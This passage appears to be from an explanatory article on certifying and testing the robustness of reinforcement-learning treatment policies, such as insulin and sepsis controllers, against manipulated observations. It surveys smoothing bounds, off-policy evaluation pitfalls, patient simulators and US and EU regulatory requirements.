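*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise partly hides the attacker's changes, which limits how much the distribution of episodes under attack can differ from the distribution without an attack.

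The attacker has a budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2} \le B,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the change at step $t$. It may spend the entire budget on one critical step or spread it out, and it can react to everything that has happened so far. Reacting makes the proof harder, because the attacker's later changes can depend on the earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can't push the guarantee below that for a much simpler attacker, one that spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

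That reduces the problem to two bell curves of the same width, one centred on 0 and the other on $B$. Suppose the noisy policy earns at least $r$ with probability $p$ when there is no attack. Then under any attack within the budget,

$$\Pr(\text{return} \ge r) \ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If $p$ is 0.90, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28. With a budget equal to the noise, we subtract 1 to get 0.28, and $\Phi(0.28)$ is 0.61. A return that the policy reached 90 percent of the time is therefore still guaranteed 61 percent of the time.

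Suppose a controller keeps a patient stable for zero to four hours and earns a reward of 1 for each hour. The developer runs many episodes with noise but no attack, records how often the controller reaches each total, and applies the formula.

| Return | No attack | Guaranteed, $B = \sigma$ | Guaranteed, $B = 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99% | 91% | 63% |
| At least 2 | 95% | 74% | 36% |
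| At least 3 | 90% | 61% | 24% |
| 4 | 80% | 44% | 12% |
| Average return | 3.64 | 2.70 | 1.35 |

The average is the sum of the four probabilities above it. No attack with $B = \sigma$ can push the expected return below 2.70, even if it changes many of the actions. A real certificate would also allow for the error in estimating the first column from a limited number of runs.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Freeway and two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car. On Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed average for the noisy policies was higher than the score that undefended policies achieved under attack. They also showed that the formula is the best possible without more information, because an attacker can reach the limit exactly for at least one environment and policy.

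The guarantee is much weaker against an attack that changes every frame. Changing all 28,224 inputs to an Atari network by one brightness level has an L2 norm of 0.66, and doing this for 1,000 frames uses a total L2 budget of about 21. To match that, the noise would need a spread of 21 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

The guarantees are easier to obtain for glucose readings. An error of 1 mg/dL in each of a day's 288 readings uses a budget of about 17. Noise with a spread of 17 mg/dL would give the guarantees in the $B = \sigma$ column, if the controller could still dose well with it. A constant error of 5 mg/dL would require noise with a spread of 85 mg/dL, and no controller could dose safely with that.

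*CROP* (2021) certifies returns in two ways. Its global method adds noise to the whole episode and bounds the average return or a chosen percentile, such as the median. Its local method works out which actions an attack could trigger in each state, follows each one to the next state, and continues until it finds the lowest total reward. This gives an absolute lower bound, but the number of branches can grow very quickly when many actions lack certificates.

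A later method, ReCePS, finds a floor on the expected return by solving a convex optimisation problem. It also handles other budgets, including limits on how many inputs the attacker may change. Li and colleagues extended it in 2026 to policies for which a bad outcome matters more than an equally large good one. Instead of the average return, they certify

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

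where $G$ is the return. With $\beta = -0.01$, a policy that always earns 100 scores 100, while one that earns 0 or 200 with equal probability scores only 57.

In this work, risk-averse training generally raised the certified floor on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, especially for large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the floor again because the policy became too cautious. As of late 2026, there is no single best certificate for the return, since the methods assume different budgets and have been tested on different tasks. Newer certificates cover a wider range of attacks and goals, but nearly all the tests are on games and small control problems.

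### How hard is it to find the best defence?

None of these training methods comes with a proof that it finds the best possible policy. McMahan and colleagues explain why one shouldn't expect such a method for observation attacks in general. They define the best defence as the policy that earns the most when the attacker knows it and responds as harmfully as possible. Finding a policy within any fixed margin of the best is NP-hard, even if neither side has memory, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

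Their argument starts with an attacker whose behaviour never changes. The policy then faces an ordinary partially observable problem, and earlier work had shown that finding even a nearly optimal policy for such problems is NP-hard. The best action can't be worked out for each true state separately, so the search is over complete policies. With 100 observations and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ ways to assign an action to each observation.

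The problem becomes much easier if the policy always observes the true state. For this case, McMahan and colleagues give polynomial-time methods for defending against attacks on the state, actions and rewards. For action attacks in an episode of fixed length, the calculation starts at the last step. For each action the policy might choose, it finds the most harmful replacement the attacker could make, then selects the action with the best result. It repeats this for each earlier step, using the values found for the step after it.

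The result doesn't rule out good defences for particular problems, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases. A particular hospital's problem may not be one of them. McMahan and colleagues computed a new route through their 10 × 10 grid, where attacks had cut the return from 3 to as little as −160. The new route passed between the two unmonitored corners and still took 18 moves, so the policy earned the full 3 under any attack. Kaplowitz and colleagues solved their short version of Freeway in two seconds.

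The theorem concerns only the difficulty of finding the best policy, not how much reward a defence can keep. In some problems the best defence loses no reward, while in others every policy loses nearly all of it because the false observations hide information the policy needs. Computing the worst-case return of a given memoryless policy takes polynomial time in a finite model. A developer with a small simulator of patients could therefore train ten such policies by different methods, calculate exactly what each would earn under the strongest attack, and keep the best, but wouldn't know how much better another policy might be.

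## How should a high-stakes policy be tested before it is trusted?

A weak test can make almost any policy look robust. Mohan and colleagues built RoAd-RL, the toolkit behind the filter results above, to make tests of policies under attack easier to repeat and compare. They ran six policies through 115,200 episodes of landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. Some of their results are easy to misread.

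### What a test should report

A test should report the return with and without an attack in its original units, because a ratio of the two doesn't show how well the policy performed to begin with. RoAd-RL reports the attacked score as a share of the ordinary one. The PPO lander scored 28 to 47 percent higher under the three attacks, but Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The policy performed little better than chance, so a small disturbance sometimes helped it.

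The PPO driving policy scored exactly 100 percent under every attack and with every filter, including one that cut another driving policy's score by about 84 percent. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the policy makes the same moves whatever it observes, which would make it immune to false observations but also unable to respond to real danger. Testing it in a few episodes with unusual traffic would help show whether it does.

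An average over attack budgets can hide a severe loss of return at one of them. RoAd-RL plots return against budget and reports the area under the curve as an overall score. Suppose a policy keeps its full return at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, and loses all of it at 0.05. Its overall score is still 0.75, so readers also need the return at each budget.

Tests should also report a clinical or physical outcome alongside the reward, measured from the true state. For an insulin controller, this could be the time spent below 70 mg/dL and the lowest level reached, both tracked until the last dose stops acting. Without such a measure, an attack that corrupts both the reward and the observation may go undetected. In MedGym, Wang and colleagues report treatment effect and safety separately, measuring effect by organ failure and safety by blood lactate over the whole course of treatment.

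Rare disasters barely change an average. Suppose 98 of 100 simulated patients under attack have a return of 100, and two die with a return of 0. The average return is 98. RoAd-RL can also compute the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst share of episodes. For the worst 5 percent of these patients, that average is 60.

Different attacks expose different weaknesses. The table shows the share of its ordinary score that each of two landers kept with no filter. SAC is a training method for continuous actions, and JSMA is an attack that changes only the most influential inputs.

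| Policy | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Lander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |

A developer who ran only FGSM would conclude that the SAC lander was nearly immune, although PGD removes 41 percent of its score. The average over the three attacks is 0.79, but an attacker can choose the most harmful one, so the developer should report the lowest result.

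At least one attacker should train against the policy under test, because trained attackers removed the most reward from the simulated robots. RoAd-RL doesn't include one yet. Its three attacks use gradients to disrupt the current action, without accounting for what happens later.

The attacker should also know about any defence. RoAd-RL computes each change against the policy without the filter and applies the filter afterwards. Averaging the last three observations helped the landers under these conditions, but an attacker who knew about the filter could add the same error to three observations in a row, and the average would contain the full error.

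A single trained policy is weak evidence about the method that produced it, because chance in training can greatly affect the result. RoAd-RL uses three random seeds, but they vary the test episodes, not the training. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of chance on a sepsis policy in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a treatment for each. When they repeated the sorting from four other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatments.

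If a developer trains ten policies and reports the one that did best under attack, that policy may have done well partly by luck against those particular attacks. Testing it against new attacks would expose this. The hospital will use only one policy, so the chosen policy needs its own full test, however well the others did.

The budget should be based on the sensor's real errors. Mohan and colleagues use budgets of up to 0.05 on both tasks without relating them to any instrument. A controller that passes a test at 1 mg/dL could still fail with a normal glucose sensor, whose errors can reach 15 mg/dL. How long the errors last also matters, because a noise spike affects one reading, while a miscalibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction for days.

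*Gimitest* describes a more flexible tool, which wraps around a simulator and runs the user's code at the start of each episode and at every step. That code could falsify a reading or change the patient's starting condition, and the tool can log what follows. A user could therefore plug in a trained attacker.

Gimitest also supports metamorphic testing, which checks whether an output changes as expected when the input changes, even if nobody knows the correct output. The ideal insulin dose for a virtual patient may be unknown, but raising the patient's glucose while keeping everything else the same should not reduce the dose. The user still has to choose the attacks, the budget and the outcome measures.

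### Would anyone attack a hospital this way?

The strongest tests assume an attacker who knows the network's parameters, reads the patient's true condition and alters the policy's inputs at every step. Few attackers could do all this, and someone with that much access to a hospital's systems could probably just change a prescription. Insulin pumps can also be attacked directly. Niu and Lam cite early experiments showing that an attacker at least 20 metres away could use unencrypted radio links to deliver a lethal dose.

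This is a good reason for hospitals to secure their drug orders and pumps before worrying about gradient attacks. It is a weaker reason to skip worst-case tests, which also cover accidents. If a controller keeps an acceptable return under the worst possible errors of up to 15 mg/dL, it will also keep one under any noise or miscalibration within that limit.

Failing a worst-case test is a serious warning about lasting faults, but a much weaker one about random noise. Suppose an attack works only if ten readings in a row are too high, and each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that a given ten readings are all too high is 1 in 1,024. If miscalibration shifts all ten in the same direction, the chance is 1 in 2.

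A policy that passes the test can still fail. A sensor stuck at 400 or a misplaced decimal point in a laboratory result can cause an error far larger than a budget of 15 mg/dL allows. The attacks in the test may also miss the worst case, as on Walker2d, where one attack did less harm than random noise. Developers should therefore test common faults directly. Gimitest treats random noise as a special type of attack, which makes tests convenient to run but does not show how likely the damage is.

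Attackers may also need less knowledge than the objection implies, because black-box attacks don't require the network's parameters. An attacker could practise against a sepsis policy on ICU-Sepsis, which anyone can download without signing a data agreement. The attack might not transfer to a real hospital's policy, though.

This reply shows only that an attacker doesn't need to know the model. The attacker still has to alter the readings, often at every step, and researchers have demonstrated these attacks mainly on games and robots. The objection is weakest where outsiders normally supply the data. Patients fill in their own questionnaires, and a language-model agent may read letters from strangers, so an attacker wouldn't have to break into anything.

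### Why old records cannot show the return under attack

Developers can't try out a doubtful treatment policy on patients, so they usually estimate its return from historical records, a procedure called **off-policy evaluation**.

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. For a patient with states $s_t$ and treatments $a_t$, the weight under attack is

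$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid \nu(s_t))}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy and $\nu(s_t)$ is the false observation. The estimated return is the average of every patient's return multiplied by their weight. This can correct for the fact that recordings of normal operation contain the wrong mix of states, but only if some patients received the treatments that the attack would cause.

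Suppose clinicians give a vasopressor to patients in shock 95 percent of the time, deciding independently at each step, and a policy always gives it. An attacker falsifies blood pressure readings to make the policy withhold it at certain steps. The table shows how many of 20,000 records, each with five decisions, would match the attacked policy.

| Doses the attack cancels | Matching records, on average | Weight of each |
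|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,476 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 815 | 25 |
| 2 | 43 | 467 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 8,864 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 3.2 million |

If an attack cancels three doses, one unusual patient can determine the estimate, and if it cancels five, the records almost certainly contain no patients to count. An attack's effect is therefore harder to estimate from the records the more it changes the treatment.

Even without an attack, few real records may match the policy being tested. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had received the treatments the learned policy recommended throughout their stay. Those patients stayed in intensive care for 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the average patient. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

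The patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unrepresentative. One estimator in the study gave its highest rating to a policy of never treating anyone, placing it above even the clinicians' own policy. The only patients who matched it had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and were at lower risk. An attack that made a policy withhold treatment could therefore appear to increase survival. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same danger with a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Clinicians rarely do this, so the estimate would leave out most of the patients who died.

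Records can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and that the records don't label these decisions. If many of the matching patients were moved to comfort care, withholding the drug would look deadlier than it is. A tester may not be able to tell from the records which error is larger.

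Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the weights, since a few very large ones suggest that the estimate is unreliable. But *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) notes that this check can't detect treatments that clinicians never gave in a particular situation. No record contains them, so there is no weight to examine.

Other estimators fill the gaps with a model of how patients respond. The model used by Gottesman and colleagues valued the learned policy at about 70 on a scale from −100 to 100. The clinicians' policy was worth 30, and a value of 50 already implied that no patient died. "Doubly robust" methods combine a model with importance sampling, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* explains that their accuracy still depends on the effective number of patients after weighting.

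The developers of the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis policy, acknowledge in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that "little inference can be drawn" where the policy and the clinicians disagree. A successful attack will often create such disagreements.

An attacker who can edit the records can also corrupt the evaluation. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that small, carefully chosen changes to the data caused large errors in many estimators. Developers should therefore not rely on the same records to train a policy and to check it for poisoning.

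A tester can still use patient records for a narrower test. The tester adds plausible errors to each recorded patient's readings, then counts how often the recommended dose changes and how often clinicians gave the new dose to similar patients. This measures only single recommendations, but it can identify the situations that most need testing in a simulator.

### What patient simulators can offer

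ICU-Sepsis, the simulator by Choudhary and colleagues, is small enough that the worst attack can be calculated exactly. It has 716 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. An episode earns 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the survival rate, which is 0.88 under the best policy.

Even an exact calculation would miss some of the harm. The simulator allows a dose only if clinicians gave it more than 20 times in that state. If a policy chooses any other dose, the simulator substitutes a random allowed one. Random dosing gives a survival rate of 0.78, the same as the clinicians' policy. An attacker who forced the best policy to choose a rare dose at every step would therefore reduce survival only to 0.78, even if those doses would kill real patients. Forcing it to choose the worst allowed dose might reduce survival further.

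When Choudhary and colleagues allowed rarer doses by lowering the threshold from 20 to 5, the best policy's survival rate rose to 0.96, compared with 0.77 in the hospital data. They suspect that the policy was exploiting rare doses that had happened to precede good outcomes.

A tester could instead run each attack twice, once with the published rule and once counting every rare dose as a death. Choudhary and colleagues rejected the second rule for their benchmark because it would make a learner's score depend too much on how quickly it learned to avoid rare doses. This concern matters less in a safety test of a finished policy. If the two results are close, the conclusion depends little on what the rare doses would have done.

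*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) presents DTR-Bench, which simulates chemotherapy, chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy, sepsis treatment and glucose control. The simulations include noise, missing measurements and differences in how patients respond to drugs, and common training methods performed inconsistently under these conditions. DTR-Bench is therefore well suited to testing the effects of ordinary faults, and a tester could add an attacker to the simulations.

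Wang and colleagues note that both ICU-Sepsis and DTR-Bench use discrete time steps and don't evaluate safety over the whole course of treatment. A patient's blood pressure could therefore fall dangerously between two decisions without affecting the result. A policy that fails in one of these simulators needs more work, but one that passes could still fail for reasons the simulator leaves out.

### What US and EU regulators ask for

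As of late 2026, neither the main US guidance on AI in medical devices nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act specifically requires developers to measure return over attacked episodes.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what developers should submit before selling an AI-enabled device and how they should manage it afterwards. The draft lists data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model among the security threats to consider. The FDA gave the final version a lower priority for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will not be legally binding.

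In August 2026, the FDA (2026) requested comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the law firm Katten. The paper's proposed framework rates risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). If regulators applied the framework to one output at a time, they could underestimate the risk from a device whose small errors add up, such as an insulin controller with a biased sensor.

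Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't specify which attacks to test, what attack budget to allow or how to measure the damage, so a developer could try to comply by testing only single outputs.

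These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment moved the start date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

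The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already applies. Niu and Lam interpret its general safety requirements to mean that an attack must not cause a device to fail, although none of its provisions is labelled "cybersecurity". Cobalt attributes the AI Act's delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines. Those standards could still specify tests over whole episodes.
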